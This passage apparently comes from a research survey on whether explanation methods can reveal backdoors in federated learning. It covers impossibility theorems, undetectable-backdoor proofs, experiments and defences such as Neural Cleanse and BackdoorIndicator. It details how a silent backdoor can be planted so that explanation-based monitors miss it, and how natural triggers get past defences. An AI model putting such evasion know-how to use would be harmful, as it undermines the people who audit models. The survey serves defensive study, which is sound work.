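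The tests have critics too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily score well. It also shows that strongly active channels tend to stay influential even after the layers above them are randomized, so some similarity between the maps before and after is expected. The paper rejects using the test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends partly on the task. Researchers still use the test; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a newer type of image model.

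Attackers can also tamper with heat maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several studies that changed an explanation without changing the prediction. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025) found that malicious participants in federated learning can degrade the shared model's heat maps by altering the colours of their training images. The model's accuracy stays high, so good accuracy is not evidence that the maps are sound.

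### What a SHAP score leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

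Suppose someone wants to use the scores to find out how a model responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether it responds at all. For any two possible responses, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a test based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a particular response in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance that it correctly clears a model that doesn't. Both are worst-case values across all the models considered. If the test's sensitivity is 80%, its specificity can be at most 20%, which is no better than guessing.

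The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that some background examples lie outside the small range the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

For example, if a model has a single feature, with a value of 5 in the input and values of 0 and 10 in the two background examples, the SHAP score is the output at 5 minus the average of the outputs at 0 and 10.

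| Model | Output at 0 | at 4 | at 5 | at 6 | at 10 | SHAP score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

A and B have the same score, although A's output doesn't depend on the feature and B's depends on it strongly. A and C behave identically around 5 but have different scores because C behaves differently at 10. A server that compared these scores would miss the difference between A and B. It would detect that C is different, but only because the background examples happen to include 10. Detecting this could be useful if C's odd behaviour at 10 were a backdoor.

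Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks, training ten on each of eight tabular and image data sets and computing scores for 20 test examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods such as plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

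An alternative to relying on explanations is to change a feature many times and watch the model's output directly. This works well for a known feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, but a server operator looking for a backdoor would not know which change to try without knowing the trigger.

The theorem covers neither Grad-CAM, whose values do not add up to a difference in output, nor plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, but a sticker on a road sign is a much larger change.

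### Complex models and interchangeable features

An explanation can be accurate and still add nothing to what the prediction revealed. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from all the functions a model could be, given what the user knows. Seeing the model's answer to one input rules some of them out, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other inputs.

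By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. These results hold for any finite number of explanations, so a server cannot get around them by adding probe inputs. But gradients become informative when the user knows that the function is smooth, with small gradients and little curvature, as does SHAP when the user knows that the tree has limited depth.

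Explanations could be useful to defenders alongside independent evidence that a model is simple. However, a malicious participant chooses what model to send, and a backdoor typically makes the output jump when a small patch appears, so the server cannot assume that the models it most needs to check are smooth. Günther and colleagues proved their results for tabular data, such as the network traffic in Sandeepa and colleagues' experiments, and left images to future work.

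Models without a backdoor can also differ in which features they rely on most. Suppose a medical table contains both body weight and body mass index, which usually rise and fall together. One accurate model may rely mostly on weight and another mostly on the index. A faithful ranking would then put a different column first for each model, so a ranking that stays the same across both must misdescribe one of them or leave the two columns unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features.

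A gap between two participants' explanations may mean only that their models relied on different but interchangeable features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that every attribution method makes assumptions, and recommends publishing those assumptions with each heat map or ranking. A server that used different background examples might flag different participants.

### Planted trigger or natural feature

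Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that an explanation can correctly show that a model relies on hats to recognise cats without establishing whether anyone planted a backdoor. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added, even though every hat picture in the training data was fairly realistic and correctly labelled.

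Natural features can act as triggers without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a model more likely to label it "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof.

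They then make an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on examples with a given feature after training on exactly $k$ other examples with it. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

If the output for "cat" on pictures with hats rises from 0.40 to 0.55 when an eleventh hat picture is added to the training set, the strength of the hat feature at ten pictures is 0.15. Khaddaj and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data, though their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation. The detector worked well against standard attacks, but it has to search the training set for poisoned examples, and a federated server doesn't have that data.

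*EX-RAY* (2021) separates planted from natural triggers by checking whether a trigger exploits ordinary differences between two classes. It needs clean examples of both classes and another tool that has already found the trigger. Even with more information, planted and natural triggers can be hard to tell apart. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which concerns models that analyse program code, a legitimate feature can act like a backdoor if a model relies on it far too heavily.

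Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a related limit. Their detector can see the entire training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. The attacker may draw poisoned examples from any distribution that overlaps with the clean one by at most $\beta$. If the detector's error probability is to stay below $\alpha$ against every such attack, the number of training examples $N$ must satisfy

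$$N \ge -\frac{L}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{L^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1)\,L}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible examples. There are $256^{784}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the detector would need more than $10^{943}$ training images.

The bound disappears when $\beta$ is zero, because the detector can then look for examples that could never occur in clean data. A federated server cannot search for those examples either. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work against particular kinds of attack, but the detector has to assume something about the attacker. They also criticise researchers for testing detectors almost exclusively on models with backdoors and not reporting false alarms on clean ones. The tests by Sandeepa and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues have a similar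 gap.

### Backdoors that no inspection finds

Wang and colleagues proved that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, even for a defender who knows the correct label for every possible input. They also argued that if inputs are uniformly distributed, the inputs a network gets wrong can occupy so little of the input space that a detector searching by following gradients will almost certainly miss them. The region named in the main text's proof sketch contains half of all inputs rather than a tiny part, but a stricter cut-off would fix this. Real photographs look nothing like uniform noise, so the result shows that such backdoors can exist, but not how often attackers could use them.

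Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved stronger results about a contractor who trains a whole model for a customer. With a secret key, the contractor can slightly alter any input to change the model's answer. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, the contractor can plant this backdoor in any classifier, and a customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot detect it. No efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

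Under the other theorem, the customer can examine every weight and all the training data. It covers random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can detect a backdoor in such a network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power.

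These theorems apply to explanations because a detector based on explanations is also an algorithm that examines the model. A program can estimate SHAP scores from a model's outputs alone, so if no efficient algorithm can distinguish two models by their outputs, no efficient comparison of their SHAP scores can either. The theorem about full access also rules out detection using explanations computed from the weights, but only for the networks it covers.

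### Weaker attackers and combined signals

A federated participant has much less control than the contractor. The server normally chooses the network's design and starting weights, and averages the participant's update with other people's. The proof for random Fourier features requires control over the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues also think an attacker who only poisons data would probably fail to make a backdoor undetectable, because statistical methods can find traces of the poisoned examples. But those methods usually need the training data, so a federated server may not be able to use them.

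Whether a defence exists also depends on what the attacker can choose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. Under a cryptographic assumption about disguising programs, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Some decision trees are easier to defend than to learn, so defence does not always require learning the function.

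Defenders can also argue that the server does not need to interpret the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions, whereas a server comparing 20 participants can use each one's attributions as a fingerprint. An unusual fingerprint may be worth investigating even if nobody can say what it means, though a matching one cannot prove that a participant is honest. Defences of this kind did reduce backdoors in tests by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues and by Ben Ghali and colleagues, but whether explanations locate triggers has to be tested separately.

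A weak signal may be more useful when combined with others. Suppose one detector compares explanations and another compares weights. Each catches 60% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of honest participants, and their errors are independent. Excluding everyone flagged by either detector would catch 84% of attackers but remove 19% of honest participants. Excluding only those flagged by both would catch 36% of attackers and remove 1% of honest participants. In practice the errors may not be independent, since both detectors could flag an honest hospital because its patients are unusual.

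Riya and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the shared model's heat maps stay consistent from round to round on images held back for testing. This could reveal a change, but the server would still have to find out who caused it and whether it was malicious.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defence may not need to detect a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data, which Fenaux and colleagues combined with other safeguards, can weaken a backdoor that nobody has identified. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get almost the same answer, so a very small trigger has little effect. The operator has to guess the trigger's size to choose the noise level, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

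Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, object that an attacker can corrupt a model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so averaging over those inputs would give the same wrong answer. They look for methods that query the model on inputs that are each typical of the data, where an accurate model must usually be right.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last three digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 700 and 500, the user picks a random number, such as 345, and asks for 700 + 345 and 500 − 345. The correct answers are 045 and 155. The user then asks for 045 + 155 and gets 200, the last three digits of 1,200. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most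 common result makes an error much less likely. Since the user never asks for 700 + 500, tampering with the program's answer to that sum doesn't affect the result.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar guarantees for machine-learning models when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These methods need only the model's answers, so they work even if the backdoor is undetectable. But the guarantees hold only if the task is simple enough, and it is not clear that image recognition is. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real systems.

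## Does a backdoor show in explanations when its trigger is absent?

A server that compares explanations normally has only inputs without the trigger, so it can detect a backdoor only if planting it also changes how the model processes those inputs. A small worked example shows that a backdoor can be planted without causing such a change. In experiments with real networks, the change often occurs, but popular explanation methods often miss it.

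### A model with a silent backdoor

Suppose a model has three inputs, each between 0 and 1. An honest participant's model simply outputs $x_1$. A malicious participant sends

$$f(x) = x_1 + 5\max(0,\; x_2 + x_3 - 1)$$

The trigger is $x_2 = x_3 = 1$. The added term is a single neuron that outputs zero unless $x_2 + x_3 > 1$.

We compute Shapley values by setting missing features to zero. On the clean input (1, 0, 0), $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other two features change nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0, 0). On (1, 1, 1), the output is 6, and $x_1$ adds 1 whatever order the features are added in. Whichever of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 5, so each averages 2.5.

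| Input | Output of $f$ | Shapley values, malicious model | Shapley values, honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), clean | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0), half the trigger | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1), trigger | 6 | (1, 2.5, 2.5) | (1, 0, 0) |

If none of the server's probe inputs contain the trigger, the explanations from both models are identical. More clean probes, a better threshold or a different clustering algorithm would not help. Plain gradients would not help either, because the neuron is switched off around the clean input and its gradient there is zero.

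The backdoor might still show by chance if the values that stand in for missing features include the trigger. If those values are (0, 1, 1), the Shapley values on the clean input become (1, −2.5, −2.5). But SHAP usually averages over many background examples, so if one in 100 contained the trigger, the last two scores would be only −0.025 each.

Random probes can also activate a backdoor by accident. If every feature is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, half of all random inputs switch on the neuron in this example. With a trigger of nine pixels and a threshold of 8 instead of 1, only one random input in 362,880 would do so.

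### Why training may leave traces

The example works because someone chose the weights by hand and gave the backdoor its own neuron. Training separates a backdoor less cleanly, because gradient descent adjusts every weight that affects the error on the poisoned examples, and the model uses many of the same weights for clean inputs.

Training also doesn't fix the threshold exactly if the poisoned examples contain either the whole trigger or none of it, because no example shows the correct output for part of the trigger. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 1, the model's output on (1, 1, 0) would be 2, and $x_2$ would have a Shapley value of 1 instead of 0. A clean picture that happens to resemble part of the trigger could then expose the backdoor. Lian and colleagues found that in real networks, a single piece of a trigger sometimes activated the backdoor even when the model was trained only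 on the complete trigger.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden keeps the model's answers on clean inputs correct, but the model can reach those answers in a different way. Explanations may reveal this difference, which is the best argument for examining them as well as predictions. The theorems on undetectable backdoors show that a backdoor doesn't have to leave a detectable difference, so we need experiments to measure how large the difference is in practice.

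### Honest and malicious federated models side by side

In an early comparison of this kind in federated learning, Bhagoji and colleagues trained one shared model with ten honest participants and another with nine honest participants and a malicious one, who wanted a particular picture misclassified. They then explained both models' decisions on a picture the attacker had targeted. Their methods included Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. The two models' maps looked almost the same.

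The malicious model misclassified the inputs being explained, so this result looks worse for explanations than a failure on clean inputs would. But the attack had no trigger, so there was no foreign object for a map to highlight. If a model classifies a sandal as a sneaker, its map can reasonably show the outline of a shoe, just as it could if the classification were correct.

The evidence is also thin, because Bhagoji and colleagues show only one example and judged it by eye. A numerical comparison might have found a difference. They compared shared models, whereas a server can examine each participant's model before averaging. Some similarity is unsurprising, since Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed in the 2018 sanity checks even when the network's weights were random.

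### Backdoored networks and clean photographs

The most direct evidence comes from outside federated learning. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting points, and six networks with backdoors. The backdoors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on clean images, but brought it close to zero on images with the trigger.

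For each image, they measured how unusual a suspect model's explanation $z$ was compared with the explanations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the normal models:

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

Here $d$ measures visual difference. If the normal models' maps differ from each other by 0.20 on average and the suspect's map differs from them by 0.24 on average, the score is 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 clean images and counted a backdoored model as detected if its average was higher than that of each of the 12 normal models.

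They also tested whether the score could pick out the images that contained the trigger. The last column of the table gives the chance that a triggered image scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Backdoored models detected from clean images | Triggered images ranked above clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 of 6 | 94–99% |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 95–99% |
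| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 96–100% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 37–93%, depending on the layer |

The four attribution methods detected backdoors almost perfectly when the trigger was present but were unreliable when it was absent. Integrated Gradients may have detected nothing on clean images, because normal models can also score high by chance. Another normal model would have at least a one-in-13 chance of scoring higher than all 12 normal models, so at least one of six would do so about 38% of the time. Grad-CAM did better than chance but still missed half of the backdoors.

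Caricatures did much better than attribution maps. A caricature is an artificial image that the program adjusts until it produces a strong version of the activity that the original image caused in one layer of the network. This result suggests that planting these backdoors changed how the networks processed clean images, but that attribution maps captured only part of the change. It gives some support to defences such as Ben Ghali and colleagues' FL-CLEANER, which compares the activity of a network's layers directly.

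A federated server's task could be easier because participants in a round start from the same weights, so honest models should differ less than networks with different random starting points. It could also be harder because honest participants can have very different data, whereas Denain and Steinhardt's normal networks all trained on the same data.

### Searching for an unknown shortcut

Related research studies models that rely on an irrelevant cue in their training data, such as a hospital's name on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. In the models they used, adding the cue to another picture changed the model's answer to that class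 more than 85% of the time, so the cue worked much like a trigger.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared these models' explanations of clean pictures with those from normal models, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps. For the tag, the scores were 0.32 to 0.42 with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that none of these methods would alert someone who did not know about the tag.

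The scores do not fully support this conclusion. On the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so most of the maps differed considerably. The comparison also lacks a baseline score for maps from two normal models. A score of about 0.37 is evidence of a backdoor only if normal models score higher than that, and it would be strong evidence if they scored 0.7.

Their study of 200 people is more convincing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a model. Among those who didn't know about possible cues, the median rating for the defective models was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made people slightly more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who did know, only people who used a method that tests a model for named concepts gave a median rating below 3.

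Adebayo and colleagues also found a problem that remains even when a server has a suspicious picture. Heat maps from normal models often highlighted the tag, even though those models did not rely on it. A heat map that highlights a sticker therefore does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations can contain information people cannot see. They also showed that the similarity score was a poor measure. In a test with artificial explanations, maps designed to expose the cue scored 0.991 on clean pictures and maps of pure noise scored 0.996.

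They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model relied on a cue, instead of measuring similarity. For each cue, they trained 100 models with the cue and 100 without it, then used 70 of each to train the classifier and 30 to test it. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on Integrated Gradients explanations of pictures that did not contain the cue. Guessing would give 50%.

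| Cue | Flat shapes, class linked to the cue | Flat shapes, other classes | 3D shapes, class linked to the cue | 3D shapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 83.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 90.1% | 68.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 85.7% | 61.0% | 100% | 98.4% |

This is strong evidence that a learned cue can affect explanations of unrelated clean pictures. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right even though Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the cue in the maps.

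A server could not easily copy the method, because the classifier had learned from 70 models that all contained the cue it was looking for. The server could train a classifier on models it had backdoored itself, but this experiment does not test whether a classifier trained on one trigger would recognise another. The pictures were also very simple.

Shortcuts may also affect explanations more than backdoors do. A model that can recognise a class by its tag doesn't need to learn as much about what the class looks like, so its explanations of untagged pictures may change a lot. An attacker who plants a backdoor also trains the model on clean pictures with correct labels, which should keep it closer to normal.

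### When the picture contains the trigger

Heat maps are more useful once someone has a picture with the trigger. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a network that identifies 14 diseases on chest X-rays, using a small block of black pixels as the trigger. In their example, Grad-CAM's map of the clean X-ray centred on the lungs. When they added the trigger, the map shifted towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. A map from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely, probably because a few black pixels are a simple pattern that early layers can detect.

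Both maps came from the same backdoored network, but the clean X-ray gave a radiologist no reason for suspicion. Nwadike and colleagues show the maps for only one patient and note that they did not test triggers in areas a doctor would expect the model to use.

Even with the trigger present, explanation maps often fail to outline it. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven explanation methods on 36 backdoored ImageNet networks. The researchers drew a box around the area each map highlighted and divided the overlap between the box and the trigger by the total area the two covered. They also replaced the pixels in the box with those of the original picture and checked whether the network then classified it correctly.

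Measuring overlap with the trigger and restoring the highlighted pixels can give very different impressions of an explanation. With a trigger of 20 by 20 pixels in the corner, Grad-CAM's average overlap on the ResNet-50 network was only 0.16, but restoring the pixels in the box corrected the answer every time. A box of 50 by 50 pixels around the whole trigger would also score 0.16 (400/2,500). On VGG-16, with a larger trigger, the overlap was 0.17, but restoring the pixels corrected only 13% of answers because the map had highlighted just a small part of the trigger. Lin and colleagues found that only LIME, a method for local linear explanations, could uncover the whole trigger.

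In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with 16 attribution methods. Their patches covered about 8% of the image, yet most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating them. Denain and Steinhardt read the same results more favourably, noting that most methods found the approximate location.

These findings are consistent with Denain and Steinhardt's near-perfect scores, because a map can look clearly abnormal without showing exactly where the trigger is. A server that only has to exclude a participant may not need the exact location, but an investigator trying to identify the trigger needs more precision.

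### Triggers made of natural features

If the trigger is an ordinary object, the server's operator might have images of it without knowing that it is the trigger. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested such triggers in federated learning. In one task, the backdoor was meant to make a hair-colour classifier answer "black" for anyone wearing sunglasses. In the other, a small blue hat above a stop sign made the model report a different sign. Two of the eight participants were malicious, and all eight took part in every round.

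The table shows the attack success rate in per cent under five ways of combining updates. FilterFL is a defence that tries to identify anything new the model has learned from an update and remove it if it looks like a backdoor.

| Rule | Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.3 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.5 | 83.6 | 99.4 |
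| Multi-Krum | 84.5 | 94.5 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.8 | 80.2 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 87.8 | 78.1 | 90.0 |

Clean accuracy was at most eight percentage points lower than when the six honest participants trained alone, and in several cases it was higher. The attackers had a large advantage because they made up a quarter of the participants and took part in every round. Even so, the results show that a natural-looking trigger can still work despite several established defences.

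Herath and colleagues did not test an explanation-based defence. Natural triggers, such as sunglasses, could make such a defence easier or harder. If 5% of a server's photographs show people in sunglasses and the server picks one photograph at random per round, as GradCAM-AE does, it has a 92% chance of using at least one of them within 50 rounds. An explanation map that highlights the glasses would be suspicious, because glasses should not affect a prediction of hair colour.

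A server that averages over all its photographs could miss the same signal. Suppose 5% of the photographs show sunglasses, and a malicious model's explanations have a similarity to the others of 0.1 on those and 0.9 on the rest. The average is still 0.86. The server could instead examine the photograph on which each participant's model gives its most unusual explanation, but honest models may also produce unusual explanations for rare photographs. The server also probably has no pictures of stop signs with a blue hat.

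Attackers can also use triggers that overlap with regions the model already relies on. *Let's Focus* (Arazzi et al., 2024) reports an average success rate of about 80% for one such attack.

### Which attacks each defence has faced

Researchers tested most published explanation-based defences only on attacks that use no trigger, so the tests did not cover backdoors whose trigger is absent. The table also includes FedCAM (the predecessor of FL-CLEANER) and two methods for tracing errors.

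| Defence | Attacks in the tests | Trigger | Inputs the server examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Random labels, swapped labels, relabelled photographs of people with black hair | None added | Ordinary inputs |
| MOAT | Unspecified poisoning, in Sandeepa and colleagues' comparison | None described | Ordinary inputs |
| GradCAM-AE | General sabotage | None | One clean image per round |
| LayerCAM-AE | General sabotage | None | One clean image per round |
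| FedCAM | General sabotage | None | A small set of clean images |
| ZTA-FL | Label flipping, other attacks on accuracy, a backdoor | Not described | A shared validation set |
| RAB²-DEF | Label flipping, a backdoor | Black cross or white square | Clean images |
| FL-CLEANER | General sabotage, two backdoor attacks | White square | Clean images |
| FedDefender | A backdoor | Patch of four by four pixels | Random images |
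| TraceFL | Label flipping | None | The misclassified input |
| ProToken | A backdoor | Nonsense phrase | Prompts containing the phrase |

SHERPA's high detection rates therefore do not show that it can find a backdoor with a trigger, and the same is true of GradCAM-AE and LayerCAM-AE. ProToken was tested with a trigger, but it starts from a prompt that contains the trigger.

RAB²-DEF, FL-CLEANER and FedDefender all reduced the success of backdoors without having the trigger, and ZTA-FL may have done so too. The malicious models in these tests must have differed from honest ones on the server's inputs, but not necessarily because of the backdoor. The attackers against RAB²-DEF probably enlarged their updates, and those against FL-CLEANER also reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Ben Ghali and colleagues require FL-CLEANER to block every participant that commits general sabotage,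 but for backdoors they require only a significant reduction in the success rate.

FedDefender provides somewhat better evidence that a backdoor shows when its trigger is absent. The attacker claimed to have far more data than it had, which gave its model more weight in the average but did not change the model itself, so the difference in the neurons' activity must have come from how the attacker trained the model. However, the participants had similar data, which made any difference easier to notice, and some of the random images could have partly activated the backdoor.

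None of these experiments combines all the conditions that make the problem hard, namely a malicious model with normal clean accuracy, an update of ordinary size, uneven data and clean probes. Until one does, Denain and Steinhardt's results are the best guide to how well attribution maps would do, even though their networks were not trained with federated learning.

### Reconstructing the trigger

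Instead of waiting for a picture with the trigger, a defender can search for one. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest patch that makes a model assign many different clean pictures to the same class. For each class $c$, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p),\, c\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers, $p$ contains the patch's colours, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model answers $c$, and the last term penalises large patches. Every class has some patch that makes the model choose it, but a class with a backdoor should need a much smaller one than the other classes, so Neural Cleanse flags any class for which this is true.

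The three-input model shows why this can work. Raising its output from 1 to 6 through the honest part alone would require increasing $x_1$ by 5, which is impossible because inputs must be between 0 and 1. The backdoor requires increasing each of the other two inputs by only 1. But a search that starts at the clean input and follows the gradient would not find this change, because the gradient is zero in the trigger's direction. The search has to start from a patch that already activates the neuron. Real networks usually respond more gradually.

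Finding a small patch is easier than finding the attacker's actual trigger. Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet network and used nine methods to generate images that might reveal them. People then chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best individual methods, they were right less than half the time on average. TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse that adds further penalties on the patch, was among the worst. No method worked in general for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as by giving it a jellybean texture.

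These results do not rule out using reconstruction as an alarm, because a suspiciously small patch would be enough to alert the server even if nobody recognised the trigger. False alarms are a more serious problem, because the search may find a natural feature, such as a tennis ball, that acts as a trigger in an honest model. Some triggers that an attacker has optimised against the shared model cause a related problem because they already work on a clean model.

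Neural Cleanse's search also takes a lot of computation. With 20 participants and 43 kinds of traffic sign, a server that checks every model would need 860 searches per round. It could check only the shared model, but averaging may have weakened the backdoor by then, and the result would not identify the attacker. The search also needs clean pictures, which not every server has.

FLIP moves the search for triggers to the participants, who do have data. Honest participants reconstruct possible triggers from the shared model, add them to their own pictures, keep the correct labels and train on the result. This teaches the model to ignore the triggers. During use, the system can also reject inputs that the model classifies with low confidence.

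FLIP does not need to identify attackers or have clean data on the server. But honest participants must do extra work, which may be too much for phones, and the reconstructed triggers must be close enough to the real one. Malicious participants can skip this work, so the outcome depends on whether honest training removes the backdoor faster than the attackers restore it.

### Probing with unusual data

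BackdoorIndicator, a defence from 2024, has the server plant its own backdoor to detect an attacker's. Before sending out the shared model, the server trains it to give chosen labels to pictures from an unrelated data set. For example, it might train a traffic-sign model to label pictures of animals as speed limit signs. When participants return their models, the server checks how accurately each one still assigns these labels.

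Honest training tends to erase the planted labels because nothing in the participants' data supports them. Training on a backdoor tends to preserve them, particularly if the attacker's target class is also the planted label, because both tasks teach the model to assign unfamiliar inputs to a class chosen in advance. If most returned models still give the planted label to 20 of 100 animal pictures and one gives it to 90, the participant who returned that model is suspect. The server doesn't need to know the trigger or the target, or to explain any prediction.

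This is an advantage over clean probes, since the server creates a difference between honest and malicious models instead of relying on an existing one. But the difference can be small in practice. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests, most of the updates BackdoorIndicator flagged were honest.

The method also assumes that pictures with the trigger are unfamiliar to the model in much the same way as the server's unrelated pictures. This is plausible for a coloured square in a corner, but less so for sunglasses, which may already appear in honest participants' photographs.

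## Can a monitor tell an attacker from an unusual honest participant?

Any detector that looks for outliers may mistake an honest participant with unusual data for an attacker. These mistakes tend to be more common when data are more uneven across participants, and they matter more when attackers are rare.

### Why honest models disagree

Suppose ten hospitals together train a model that scores patients for a lung disease using two yes-or-no features, fever and a blood marker. At the start of a round, the shared model gives both features a weight of 0.5. Nine general hospitals find fever slightly more useful and return weights of 0.6 for fever and 0.4 for the marker. The tenth hospital treats a rare form of the disease. Almost everyone it tests has a fever, with or without the disease, so its model learns to rely on the marker, and it returns 0.2 for fever and 0.9 for the marker.

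The general hospitals' update is (0.1, −0.1) and the specialist's is (−0.3, 0.4). Their cosine similarity is −0.99, so they point in nearly opposite directions. *FedXDS* (Hoefler, 2025) describes such contradictory updates as a basic obstacle to federated learning, even without an attacker.

Comparing explanations does not solve the problem. If missing features count as zero, the Shapley values for a patient with both features equal the model's weights, so the general hospitals' models rank fever first and the specialist's model ranks the marker first. Zheng and colleagues note that heat maps also vary more on uneven data.

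Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Neighbors Know* that when one class dominates an honest participant's data, as with the bird photographers in the FLForensics example, a detector may mistake the model's bias for a backdoor targeting that class.

### How researchers simulate uneven data

The Dirichlet distribution that most experiments use comes in two versions. In the one that Hsu, Qi and Brown describe in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), each participant receives a random list of class shares $q$ that add up to one. The probability density of a list is

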